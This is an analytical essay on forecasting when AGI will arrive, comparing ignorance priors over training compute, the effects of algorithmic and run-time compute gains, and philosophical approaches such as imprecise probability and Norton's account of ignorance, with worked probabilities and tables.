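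probability of AGI per year = probability per OOM × OOMs of growth per year.

In the running example, the log-uniform prior gives each OOM a probability of 1/14, and the frontier grows by half an OOM a year. Each of the 28 years from late 2026 to late 2054 therefore gets a probability of 1/28, or 3.6 percent. As long as growth is steady, spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is the same as spreading it evenly over years, so someone could make the same forecast by giving those 28 years equal probability without considering compute.

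The 3.6 percent is a share of the original prior. If AGI has not arrived by late 2036, all the probability falls in the remaining 18 years, 5.6 percent in each.

The two spreads stop matching when growth changes speed. If the frontier grew by only 0.1 OOMs a year, each year would get 1/140 of the prior, or 0.7 percent. The forecaster's opinion about C would be the same as before, but developers would test much less of the range in a typical year.

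### Soon or much later

Carl Shulman used this reasoning in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The computation used in machine learning had grown by perhaps 24 OOMs since 1952, with slightly more than half of that growth before 2010. Developers were therefore moving through the possible values of C about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history, so each year had a much higher chance of producing AGI.

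Shulman's range ran from a tiny fraction of an insect's brain up to brute-force evolution, minus some easy savings such as not repeating the same fatal mutations. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half the remaining OOMs in slightly over ten years. Starting from a roughly even spread, he therefore put about half his probability on that period, assuming people ever build AGI. The running example also gives 50 percent in ten years if the frontier grows at the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI measures.

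Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had thought it unreasonable to single out the present decade for AGI, but changed his mind after deciding that we should spread our uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, rather than over years. He expected effective compute to grow by about 5 OOMs in the four years after GPT-4 and by more than 10 over the decade. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, had provided only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.

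Aschenbrenner expected much slower growth from the early 2030s because companies could hardly spend more than $100 billion to $1 trillion on a training cluster. He also argued that chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once, and that most scientific talent would already be working on AI. He thought that if the scale-up did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

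Suppose the frontier in the running example grows by half an OOM a year until late 2036 and by 0.1 OOMs a year after that. The probability of AGI is still 36 percent in the first ten years, but it is 7 percent in the next ten. The median moves from 2040 to 2056, and the frontier doesn't reach 10^41 FLOP until 2126. The first decade is the most likely one for AGI, even though AGI is more likely than not to come later.

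Part of this argument holds for almost any prior. Growth in compute slows by a factor of five in 2036, so the probability of AGI per year also falls by a factor of five, unless the prior jumps at that point. With a bell-curve prior centered on 10^34 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the probability per year climbs from 0.4 percent now to 5.4 percent just before the slowdown, then drops to 1.1 percent.

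But the probability of AGI in the fast years depends on giving each OOM equal weight. An even spread over C puts about a billionth of the probability before the slowdown, with a median around 2123, while an even spread over 1/C puts nearly all of the probability before the slowdown. "Soon or much later" therefore follows from the growth figures only when they are combined with a log-uniform prior or something close to it.

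The argument also assumes that the slowdown will happen. Shulman expected AI systems to speed up AI research well before they could match people at everything, perhaps cutting the time algorithms take to double in efficiency from eight months to four. In that case, growth could accelerate just when Aschenbrenner expected the money to run out, and the decades of slow growth might not happen.

### The algorithms of which year?

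The running example has so far ignored better algorithms, which lower C. Any figure for C therefore applies only to the methods of a particular time. Cotra asked how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI using only the knowledge of 2020, and forecast later improvements in algorithms separately.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) makes her question more concrete. Kokotajlo imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, so that projects that would have used 10^23 FLOP in 2020 can use 10^35. He describes five things researchers could then build, including a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on every game in a large online store, and a rerun of evolution in a virtual world. The rerun would have to use a million times less compute than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, which he thought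 plausible because breeders could select directly for intelligence.

He then asked how likely it was that at least one such project would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020. He answered 90 percent, and said he would have answered 99 if he had trusted only his own reasoning. Cotra's distribution implied about 50 percent. Kokotajlo estimated that moving from 50 to 80 percent would make the median date about ten years earlier, around 2040 instead of around 2050.

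A log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP gives 12/18, or 67 percent, which is between the two, but it doesn't consider any specific projects. Kokotajlo's method has the advantage that a critic can examine each project and say why it would fail. However, it relies on one person's sense of what would work at a scale nobody had tried.

### Adding better algorithms

To include future algorithms in the running example, we need to know how quickly they reduce the computation required. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it falls about sixfold a year. They first combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. According to Epoch AI, a statistical analysis of the leading models then separated the improvement due to more training computation from that due to better software.

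A sixfold gain is 0.78 OOMs. Together with the frontier's physical growth of 0.5 OOMs, it lets developers cover 1.28 OOMs of the range each year. Over ten years they cover 12.8 of the 14 OOMs, so the probability of AGI by then is 91 percent, compared with 36 percent from physical growth alone. Better algorithms therefore contribute more to the forecast than larger training runs.

Other estimates of the gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of about threefold to fourfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic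 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Probability of AGI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 14 years |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 55% | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 70% | 7 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 91% | 5.5 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low estimate) | 100% | 4 years |

These studies don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure is for how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' published methods and even train on the output of the leaders' models, but neither helps anyone reach a level that no model has reached. MIRI's figure therefore probably overstates how fast C falls. Patel and Han's figure probably understates it, because they used only public methods and at most 10^19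 FLOP per run.

The small scale matters because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many methods work this way, no single multiplier converts physical computation into effective compute. A forecaster whose prior extends to 10^41 FLOP has to guess how well today's methods would work in runs far larger than anyone has tried.

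Adding the two growth rates also treats them as independent, which they are not. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same labor, ten times as much research compute makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI systems made up for it by adding a great deal of research labor. Shulman noted that some methods help only in large models, so part of what looks like better software comes from spending more on hardware.

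### Counting the same gains twice

Suppose algorithms have improved sixfold a year since 2020. The total gain over six years is about 47,000-fold, or 4.7 OOMs. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is then equivalent to one of about 10^31.7 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. We can use either number for the frontier, as long as C assumes the same year's algorithms.

Mixing them is a mistake. In the running example, C lies between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP with the algorithms of 2026, so the range already reflects past algorithmic improvements. A forecaster who keeps that range but counts those improvements again, by putting the frontier at 10^31.7 FLOP, rules out 4.7 OOMs that no training run has tested. If algorithms stop improving, this error raises the probability of AGI within ten years from 36 to 54 percent. If they improve sixfold each year, it shortens the median wait from 5.5 years to 3.7.

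Changing the reference year, like changing the unit, multiplies every amount by the same number, so a log-uniform prior stays log-uniform but its endpoints have to change. The upper endpoint is hard to convert, because the 10^41 FLOP describes what evolution did and has no reference year. If we take it as the most that AGI could need with the methods of 2020, it becomes 10^36.3 FLOP with those of 2026, which leaves only 9.3 OOMs, and 54 percent is the right answer. If we take it as the compute an evolutionary search needs, which better training methods have done little to reduce, it is still 10^41 FLOP and the answer is 36 percent.

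We can also convert the Compute Fairy's gift to a date. If sixfold gains continue, the running example's frontier will be equivalent to 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms by about mid-2029. With threefold gains since 2020, this happens in early 2032, and with no gains, in 2042. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo in 2021 should therefore expect transformative AI fairly soon, but with less than 90 percent confidence, because the runs so far have already ruled out the lower part of the range.

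### When the largest run stops mattering

Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which Kaplan attributes to algorithms having driven most of the recent growth in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the forefront without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Computation would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but developers would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

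In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, which would still be consistent with Kaplan's statement because "most" allows exceptions.

Even so, Kaplan's prediction shows that a prior over raw FLOP can mislead by ignoring algorithmic progress. Suppose the largest run stays at 10^27 FLOP forever. If we leave out algorithms, developers never test another value of C, so AGI never arrives. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, developers still cover 7.8 OOMs of the range in ten years, and the probability of AGI by then is 56 percent.

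The lower endpoint becomes temporary too. If a run of 10^27 FLOP fails in 2026, we learn that C is higher than 10^27 with 2026 methods. But if C is 3 × 10^28 FLOP at that point, two years of sixfold annual gains would bring it below 10^27, and a run of the same size would then succeed. A prior over raw FLOP can still coherently describe how much compute AGI would take today. Turning it into a date requires a forecast of algorithmic progress, which on Kaplan's account now matters more than the growth of the largest run.

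### Computation at run time

C covers only training, but a trained model can also do better on a task by using more computation at run time. Aschenbrenner cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs more computation at run time made up for one OOM less in training. He guessed that 4 OOMs more at run time might be worth 3 OOMs of training. In the running example, a one-time gain of 3 OOMs would raise the probability of AGI within ten years from 36 to 57 percent, before counting any other algorithmic progress.

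*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) says that some models benefit from extra computation only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. Some recent models keep improving, and Tillman expects developers to get better at training models that do this.

The training requirement then depends on the budget for running the system. A system trained with 10^28 FLOP might match a person at every task with a million dollars of computation per task, while one trained with 10^31 FLOP might need only a dollar. The forecaster therefore has to fix a run-time budget before asking about C. If run-time and training computation trade off at a constant rate in OOMs, as they did in Hex, changing the budget shifts the prior and its endpoints along the logarithmic scale without changing the prior's shape. Two forecasters with log-uniform priors can therefore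 still disagree because they have different budgets in mind.

### Task length as the unknown

Some forecasters now avoid C by measuring what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues inferred in 2025, from the trend in their capability scores, that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling about every five months. One of the main unknowns in the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in December 2025 and have since updated, is the time horizon that AI would need to take over an AI company's coding.

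The unknown is now a number of hours instead of a number of FLOP, and we again have to choose whether to spread probability evenly over the number or over its logarithm. Suppose that the leading models have a time horizon of 20 hours, that it grows tenfold a year, and that AGI needs a time horizon between 20 hours and 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work. Models then cross this range in four years. An even spread over the logarithm of the time horizon gives a 50 percent probability of AGI within two years. An even spread over the time horizon itself gives about 1 percent, because models would reach only 2,000 hours in that time.

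The median waits are 2 and 3.7 years, a much smaller gap than the 13 years between the medians for C and log C. The gap is smaller because the range here covers four OOMs instead of 14, and models cross it quickly. But the upper endpoint is just as arbitrary. Raising it from 100 years of work to 1,000 adds one year to the time models take to cross the range.

The log scale has some support here. Ho and colleagues compared their capability score with METR's time horizons and found that the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of task length, a fit that explains 85 percent of the variation. An even spread over the score is therefore close to an even spread over log task length. The benchmark data also fix the score only up to stretching the scale and moving its zero, which are exactly the changes of variable that keep a flat density flat.

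The scale still depends on Ho and colleagues' modeling assumption that success on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. And nobody knows what score or task length corresponds to AGI. A model that finishes half of its week-long assignments might still be a poor replacement for an employee.

Measures of capability can also change at different speeds. Pachocki proposes tracking pretraining loss, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers a good candidate. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on benchmark scores has not sped up nearly as much. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the loss AGI needs would therefore have brought the date forward sharply this year, while one who uses benchmark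 scores would have moved it much less.

Earlier models show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 went through much more reinforcement learning and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, compared with GPT-4o's 127, according to 机器之心. This kind of progress makes no difference to a prior over loss, but it shows up clearly in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

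### Broad forecasts and one-sided errors

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of dates, because well-informed experts have disagreed for years and half the time the other side will turn out to have seen things more clearly. Many of these experts also have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years.

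Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years.

The running example gives figures similar to Ord's if growth slows in 2036 and we leave out better algorithms. The 80 percent interval is about 3 to 86 years and the chance of AGI within five years is 18 percent, although the median, 2056, is much later than Ord's. With sixfold gains from algorithms, the interval shrinks to between one and ten years. Someone with a forecast as broad as Ord's would therefore have to reject the range, the log-uniform prior or the sixfold gains. The upper limit of 10^41 FLOP and the assumption that the gains will continue are the most likely to be wrong.

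Forecasters' recent errors are a reason to move the whole distribution earlier. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had improved on MMLU, a benchmark with many graduate-level science questions, much faster than AI researchers and students had forecast. Ord cites surveys that asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts of the time remaining became about 30 percent shorter.

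If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, forecasters should have moved further to begin with. Ord reports that the average forecast on the website Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 in five years, which is hard to explain as a series of unrelated surprises. But these surprises all come from a few years of fast progress. Forecasters can learn from them to put more probability on the near future without learning much about how long AGI would take if progress stalled, so the surprises do little to weaken Ord's case for a long tail.

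### How much the prior still matters

Direct evidence about what models can do affects some priors much more than others. Suppose a forecaster judges that today's capabilities would be ten times as likely if C were below 10^30 FLOP as if C were higher. We multiply the probability of each value below 10^30 by ten, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. If algorithms don't improve, the probability of AGI within ten years rises from 36 to 78 percent under the log-uniform prior, from 41 to 82 percent under an even spread over log log C, and from 25 to 57 percent under the bell curve centered on 10^34 FLOP. Under an even spread over C, it stays at about one in a billion.

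So moderately strong evidence changes the forecast more than switching between the less extreme priors would. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but some such factor is hard to avoid now that, as Ord notes, an article in *Nature* has argued that the leading models already count as AGI. Shulman said that in 2005 he would have lowered his near-term probability because nothing looked close to AGI. Today the same kind of observation raises that probability. For the next five years or so, measured capabilities and their trends are a better guide than any ignorance prior. The prior matters more for later decades, when today's trends may have ended and the forecaster has little else to go on.

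Forecasts from trends can still depend on how the possibilities are divided into equally likely cases, the kind of choice Laplace warned about. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion of Cotra's report, one participant suggested naively giving equal chances to progress being slower than the trend, about on trend, or faster. AGI arrives within five to ten years in two of the three cases, so its probability is about 66 percent. Splitting the first case into "slightly slower" and "much slower," and assuming that AGI would come later in both, would give four cases and a probability of 50 percent.

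## Ways of responding when ignorance does not fix a prior

A forecaster who needs a prior for the later decades cannot get one from ignorance alone. Among philosophers who have faced the same problem in other subjects, some look for the right variable, some combine several variables, some give up on a single probability, and some admit that the choice is personal. These responses lead to very different forecasts in the running example.

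### Choosing the variable that explains the others

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a driver, Sue, who has covered 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. An even spread of probability over durations gives a 50 percent chance that the trip took at most an hour and a half. An even spread over speeds gives 67 percent, because the trip takes at most an hour and a half when the speed is at least 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 67 percent because, with the distance fixed, Sue's speed causes the duration of her trip and not the other way around. He proposes always spreading probability evenly over the more basic variable, meaning the one that helps explain the other.

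Another of his examples makes this attractive. Someone draws a marble from a bag of only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The lamp has two states, but we should give "on" a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, because the draw explains the lamp's state.

Huemer's principle helps a little with AGI. The training requirement, C, and the growth of the frontier explain when AGI arrives, and the date does not explain C. We should therefore put the prior on C and derive the date from it. But C, log C and 1/C are three ways of writing the same fact, and none causes the others. Huemer accepts that his principle cannot settle such cases, where the probabilities may be indeterminate or we may need another principle.

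We could instead look for a quantity that explains C and spread the prior evenly over that. Suppose AGI has to learn many separate skills, each of which takes the same amount of computation. An even spread over the number of skills is then an even spread over C, and the probability of AGI within ten years is one in a billion. Or suppose C depends on how many algorithmic insights researchers have had, and each insight divides the requirement by ten. An even spread over the number of insights is roughly an even spread over log C, which gives 36 percent. Or suppose a system's capability is proportional to log C, and we know the level AGI needs but not how much each OOM adds. An even spread over that amount gives 46 percent.

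Research effort explains which insights people have had, so perhaps we should go back a step further and spread probability over the effort that AGI will take, as Davidson did in some of his models. Each of these choices depends on a theory of how AI progresses. A forecaster with good evidence for one of these theories could use Huemer's principle, but would no longer be starting from ignorance.

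Huemer uses the principle mainly to defend Laplace's rule of succession. He argues that the chance of success on each trial explains the sequence of successes and failures, so we should spread probability evenly over the possible values of that chance. For AGI, however, we still have to choose the length of a trial. Huemer counts the parts of a thing as more basic than the whole, which suggests that we should prefer the chance per month to the chance per year, and the chance per day to both. With one-day trials, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 99.97 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

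Huemer also discusses what to do when we don't know the most basic level. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and, if we discover a deeper one, revising our beliefs as if we had known about it all along. For example, a chemist might spread probability over arrangements of atoms and then revise it after learning that atoms have parts. A forecaster who began with the number of skills and then thought of the number of insights would go from one in a billion to 36 percent without learning anything new about C. If people disagree about which level exists, Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference to their theories first. Giving equal weight to the three theories above produces a 27 percent chance of AGI within ten years.

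### Averaging over variables

We can do the same with the four priors from the running example. Equal weights on even spreads over C, log C, 1/C and log log C give

(0.000000001 + 0.357 + 0.99999 + 0.407) / 4 ≈ 0.44,

or a 44 percent chance of AGI within ten years.

The distribution behind this moderate-looking number is strange. The average puts 26 percent of the probability in the lowest OOM, almost all of it from the even spread over 1/C, and 26 percent in the highest, almost all from the even spread over C. The twelve OOMs in between share the remaining 48 percent. Nobody has given a reason to think that C is probably at one end of its range or the other.

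The result also depends on when we take the average. Suppose a forecaster had given the four priors equal weight in 2018, with the computation used for GPT-1 as the lower limit. If no training run since then has reached C, the even spread over 1/C has lost almost all its weight, because it gave this outcome almost no probability. The weights are now 46 percent on C, 29 percent on log C and 25 percent on log log C, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 21 percent. A forecaster who first gives the four priors equal weight today gets more than twice that chance.

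Other weights can give very different answers. With 70 percent on the even spread over C and 10 percent on each of the others, the ten-year probability is 18 percent. With the 70 percent on 1/C instead, it is 78 percent. Ignorance is no reason to prefer one set of weights over another, so Davidson had to choose his own by judgment.

Equal weights still involve a choice, because the average depends on which variables are listed. Adding the number of parameters and the pretraining loss lowers it from 44 to 39 percent. We could try to include every variable that is a power of C by spreading weight evenly over k, the exponent in the density C^(−k). If k runs from 0 to 2, the ten-year probability is 48 percent. It rises to 65 percent if k runs from 0 to 3, which adds variables as extreme as 1/C², and falls to 32 percent if k runs from −1 to 2, which adds C² instead. The endpoints for k matter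 as much as the endpoints for C did, and we know even less about what they should be.

### Keeping a set of priors

The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James M. Joyce, among others, think that someone with very little evidence should have beliefs represented by a set of probability distributions rather than a single probability. This approach is called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates one of Joyce's reasons with two coins. We know one is fair and have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred throws. We know nothing about the bias of the other. If we have to give a single probability of heads, we will probably say 50 percent for both. With sets, we can give 50 percent for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 100 percent for the other, which shows how much less we know about it.

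The philosopher Jake Chandler has turned Bertrand's paradox into an argument for using sets of distributions. If we suspend judgment about a quantity X, it seems that we should treat equal ranges of it alike. We should also suspend judgment about any other quantity that describes the same thing, such as 1/X. No single distribution can treat equal ranges alike for both X and 1/X, but the set of all distributions can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related. C and the number of AGIs per unit of computation are also inversely related.

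If we keep all four priors from the running example, the probability of AGI within ten years is an interval from one in a billion to 99.999 percent. This reflects the forecaster's ignorance better than 44 percent does, but waiting does little to narrow the interval. If ten years pass without AGI and we update each prior separately, the interval for the following ten years runs from 1 in 10,000 to 99.999 percent. After sixteen years without AGI, it still runs from 10 to 99.999 percent. It shrinks to a single value after eighteen years, when the frontier is due to cross the rest of the range within a decade, but only because all four priors have the same upper limit.

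Averaging the priors reduces the weight on those that predict badly as evidence comes in, whereas a set of priors keeps them all. For example, the uniform prior over 1/C gives a decade without AGI a probability of only 1 in 100,000, but after such a decade it would still determine the top of the set's interval.

The problem is worse if the set contains every distribution, as Chandler's argument suggests. However far the frontier advances, some distributions in the set will put C just above it and others will put C at the upper limit. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 throws. If we start with every distribution over the bias, the probability of heads on the next throw can still be anything between 0 and 1. Joyce accepts this, writing, "You cannot learn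 anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." Vallinder replies that if we include every prior the evidence allows, almost all our beliefs start in this condition, so we could hardly learn anything.

Vallinder proves that the problem can remain even after we remove the most extreme starting probabilities. If the priors begin with probabilities of heads anywhere between, say, 10 and 90 percent, some can be so resistant to evidence that the whole range remains after any number of throws. We also have to limit this resistance. If each prior counts for at most ten imaginary throws, for example, 500 heads in 1,000 throws narrow the range to between 49.5 and 50.5 percent. But the evidence gives us no reason to choose ten. Vallinder concludes that the starting set must be largely subjective, so sets lose much of their advantage over a single subjective prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise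 Probability* presents this as a dilemma for people who think that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, because escaping inertia seems to require something more.

Walley was not troubled by inertia. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state of mind, and that priors close to it could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise probabilities allow better learning from evidence than single probabilities do, and are more stable when only the presentation of a problem changes.

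A forecaster could also discard any prior that gave the evidence a very small probability. Applied to the years since 2018, this would remove the even spread over 1/C and lower the top of the ten-year interval from 99.999 to 41 percent. The bottom would remain at one in a billion, because the even spread over C gave the absence of AGI a higher probability than any other prior did and so would be kept. The forecaster would also have to choose the cutoff for discarding a prior.

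### Learning and acting with a set

The philosopher Roger White objects that learning something can make an imprecise belief vaguer. In a version of his example adapted to C, someone who knows C takes a fair coin and paints over the marks that show which side is which. They write whichever is true of "C is below 10^34" and "C is above 10^34" on the heads side, and the false statement on the tails side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "C is below 10^34" facing up.

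Before the throw, all four priors gave heads a probability of 50 percent. Now the coin shows heads only if the visible statement is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability that C is below 10^34, which ranges from one in ten million to nearly 1 across the four priors. The same would happen if the other statement were facing up. White thinks that if we know our belief will become this vague whichever side we see, it should be vague already.

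As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a defender of sets of priors can reply that the visible statement is evidence about the coin for anyone who thinks C is probably low or probably high. Forecasters with different single priors would also agree about the coin at first and disagree after seeing it. This makes the widening less mysterious, but a forecaster may still find it harder to choose a bet after seeing the coin than before.

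Sets of priors also make it harder to choose between actions. One common rule is to reject an action only if some alternative is better under every prior in the set. In Davidson's example, investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it isn't, while not investing is worth 1. If "near" means within ten years, investing is worth about 1.1 under the log-uniform prior, 3 under the even spread over 1/C and almost nothing under the even spread over C, so the rule permits either choice. The rule would still give a clear answer about a project that pays off if AGI arrives before 2055, because AGI arrives before then under all four priors, but only because they have the same upper limit.

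Adam Elga, another philosopher, argued that using sets of priors leads to bad decisions. Suppose one bet loses $10 if AGI arrives within ten years and wins $15 if it doesn't, while a second bet wins $15 if AGI arrives within ten years and loses $10 if it doesn't. With the four priors, the expected value of each bet ranges from nearly −$10 to nearly $15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5. Elga claimed that no decision rule for sets could forbid this, and later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this rule leads to strange choices in other cases, and that refusing both bets can be legitimate.

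Carr argues that precise probabilities can do everything sets of probabilities can, and do it better. On this view, we can represent the same uncertainty by holding a precise probability while being unsure which probability the evidence supports. But someone who follows this advice for C still has to decide which precise probability to hold.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Averages and sets both start from probability distributions. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. He thinks that the principle of indifference is almost a platitude, and that the contradictions arise because we also assume that degrees of belief add up as probabilities do.

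Suppose we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. We have no reason to think any of the three more likely than the others, so equal probabilities give France 1/3. If we combine Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, we also have no reason to think France more or less likely than the British Isles, and equal probabilities give France 1/2. Norton instead has a completely ignorant person assign the same value, which he calls I for ignorance, to every claim that could be either true or false, including the claims that the man comes from France, from Ireland and from the British Isles.

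In the running example, "C is at most 10^32," "C is more than 10^32" and "C is at most 10^40" all get the value I. Changing the variable makes no difference, because every range still gets the value I.

Norton also criticizes the change-of-unit argument for the log-uniform prior. If one person measures a time in minutes and another measures it in seconds, they know that one number is sixty times the other, so they are not in exactly the same position. He thinks we can safely require the same distribution only when two descriptions are perfectly symmetric, so that the same rule converts each into the other, as when we exchange wine and water.

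A similar exchange replaces C with 10^68/C, which swaps the two ends of the range and, if done twice, returns the original value. A prior unchanged by this exchange must put half of its probability below 10^34 FLOP, but it need not be log-uniform, and its ten-year probability can be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Replacing C with 10^27 + 10^41 − C also swaps the ends, but a prior unchanged by that exchange must put half of its probability below 5 × 10^40 FLOP. Norton proves that no distribution can satisfy two requirements that conflict in this way. Jaynes had admitted in 1973 that ignorance could impose more symmetries than any distribution can have, but he never found a general solution.

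Norton's position avoids the paradox, but it does not help a forecaster choose a date. "AGI within two years" and "AGI within twenty years" both get the value I, although the first cannot be true unless the second is. Norton requires only that the second get no less belief than the first. He also acknowledges that this state of belief resists Bayesian updating. His view is more useful as a criticism of the term "ignorance prior." According to Norton, such a prior can express partial ignorance at best, because we need to know something before we can choose which possibilities to treat as equal.

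### Choosing a prior for its consequences

A forecaster who needs a probability can admit that the prior is subjective. The philosopher William James thought we were free to believe what we like as long as it fits the evidence, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took a similar view of probabilities. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines White's arguments that a body of evidence permits only one set of beliefs, and his defense of the principle of indifference, and finds that none of them succeed. If evidence can permit more than one prior, two forecasters can disagree about C without either making a mistake.

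People can still reject a prior if they cannot believe what follows from it. Huemer does this with a prior for an unfamiliar physical process with two possible outcomes. He spreads probability evenly over the chance of each outcome, but this leaves no probability for a strict law that always produces the same one, so he considers reserving half the probability for such laws. After a single trial, the new prior gives an 83 percent chance that the next trial will have the same outcome, compared with 67 percent under Laplace's rule. Huemer finds this "scarcely believable" and looks for ways to correct it.

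We can treat C in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks no single OOM deserves more than a quarter of the probability. For densities of the form C^(−k), this limits k to between about 0.88 and 1.12, and the ten-year probability to between 6 and 77 percent. Lowering the limit to a tenth narrows the ten-year probability to between 27 and 45 percent. Both limits exclude the uniform priors over C and 1/C and leave priors close to the log-uniform one.

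But a forecaster who thinks in FLOP could make a similar judgment and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose this person divides the range into ten parts with equal numbers of FLOP and thinks no part deserves more than a quarter of the probability. The chance of AGI within ten years is then at most about 4 in a million. Examining a prior's consequences helps forecasters make it fit their other opinions, but they must already have some opinions about C.

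### Which evidence makes the priors agree

Subjective priors would matter less if evidence eventually brought forecasters into agreement. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, people with different priors will come to agree as they gather more evidence. Huemer points out that these theorems do not guarantee agreement after any particular amount of evidence. However much evidence people gather, some priors that meet the conditions will still lead to probabilities that are arbitrarily far apart.

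The absence of AGI is especially weak evidence for this purpose, because a failed run leaves the relative probabilities of all the higher values of C unchanged. Someone who thought the highest OOM was ten times as likely as the one below it still thinks so. Failed runs can make us doubt the even spread over 1/C, but they do not show where C lies among the higher values.

Evidence about how capability grows with computation could do more to fix a prior. Suppose that systems have gained 10 points on some scale of capability with each OOM of training computation, and that AGI requires 50 points more than the best system has today. If the trend continues, AGI will require five more OOMs, for a total of 10^32 FLOP. If the required level is uncertain by 10 points, the estimate is uncertain by one OOM.

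In general, suppose we have an estimate, e, of log C, and that its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ OOMs. On a logarithmic scale, a prior proportional to C^(−k) multiplies the density by 10^(1−k) with each OOM. As long as the endpoints are far away, combining this prior with the estimate gives another bell curve with the same width, centered on

e + 2.3 × (1 − k) × σ².

The prior therefore shifts the estimate in proportion to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the shift to a quarter. The table shows the median remaining wait for AGI, measured from late 2036 in the second row and from late 2026 in the others.

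| Evidence | Even spread over C | Even spread over log C | Even spread over 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 years | 14 years | 7 months |
| Ten years without AGI | 17 years | 9 years | 7 months |
| Estimate of 10^32 FLOP, error of 1 OOM | 14.6 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| Estimate of 10^32 FLOP, error of 0.5 OOMs | 11.2 years | 10 years | 8.8 years |

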